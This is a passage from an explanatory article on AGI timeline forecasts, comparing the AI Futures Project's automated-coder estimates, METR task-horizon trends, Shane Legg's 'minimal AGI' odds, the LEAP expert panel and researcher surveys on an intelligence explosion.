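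The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, builds a more elaborate forecast on the same trend. The forecast's milestone is an automated coder, meaning AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In spring 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the trend's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5. Jason Lee (2026) gives Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder as 2028 in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?").

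The method depends most on the assumption that success at work keeps pace with success on METR's tasks. A constant gap between the two would cause only a short delay. If horizons on real jobs were 33 times shorter than on tests, as Naam estimated for OpenAI, closing the gap would take five doublings, or 20 months at Kokotajlo's pace. But if horizons at work also grow more slowly, the delay gets longer every year and the method gives no reliable date. A single date also leaves out how uncertain the forecast is. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentile dates for superintelligence were 2027 and 2195.

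In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, used METR's trend to push back his forecast dates. He had thought that a big increase in reinforcement learning might raise the 50% horizon to eight hours by then. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours, so he gave less weight to very early dates. That was a reasonable response to a failed prediction, but it assumed that a few months of results were a good guide to the next few years. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the following February.

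Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecasts an easier milestone that he calls "minimal AGI". In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he defines it as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and puts the chance of reaching it by 2028 at 50%. He expected full AGI, which covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies, three to six years after minimal AGI. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports his newer, provisional estimate.

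Legg's forecast depends almost entirely on which tasks count as typical. The best models of 2026 may already be close if these are tasks a person can finish in an afternoon. But if they include learning a new job over several months and remembering it, the models need an ability on which GPT-5 scored zero in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

Other forecasts give much later dates. Lee reports a median of 2050 from LEAP, a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters. LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the human cost. That is far more demanding than minimal AGI, but the difference in definitions explains only part of the gap, since even full AGI would arrive by the early 2030s on Legg's timetable. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* dates the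 survey to April and May 2026, before the largest results in mathematics, so the panel's views may have changed since. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that prediction markets and models based on computing power fall in between, with central estimates in the 2030s.

The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI, so the forecast can't be shown to be wrong. Benaich grades his predictions every year, and Lee asks how anyone could grade this one.

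### After human-level AI

A date for human-level AI is still not a date for a singularity. Grace and colleagues asked researchers what would follow, and the median answers in 2023 were:

| | Within 2 years of human-level AI | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive improvement in global technology | 20% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than people at all tasks | 10% | 60% |

The two-year figures were the same in 2016, so researchers had moved their forecast for human-level AI 14 years earlier without becoming any more confident that an explosion would quickly follow it. In the 2016 survey, half of respondents gave the argument for an intelligence explosion at most a 40% chance of being broadly correct, while 29% gave it more than 60%.

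These researchers were badly wrong about when AI would reach milestones in mathematics, and they answered before AI companies had published any figures on how much AI was speeding up the companies' own research. Their doubts about an intelligence explosion may turn out to be just as wrong.
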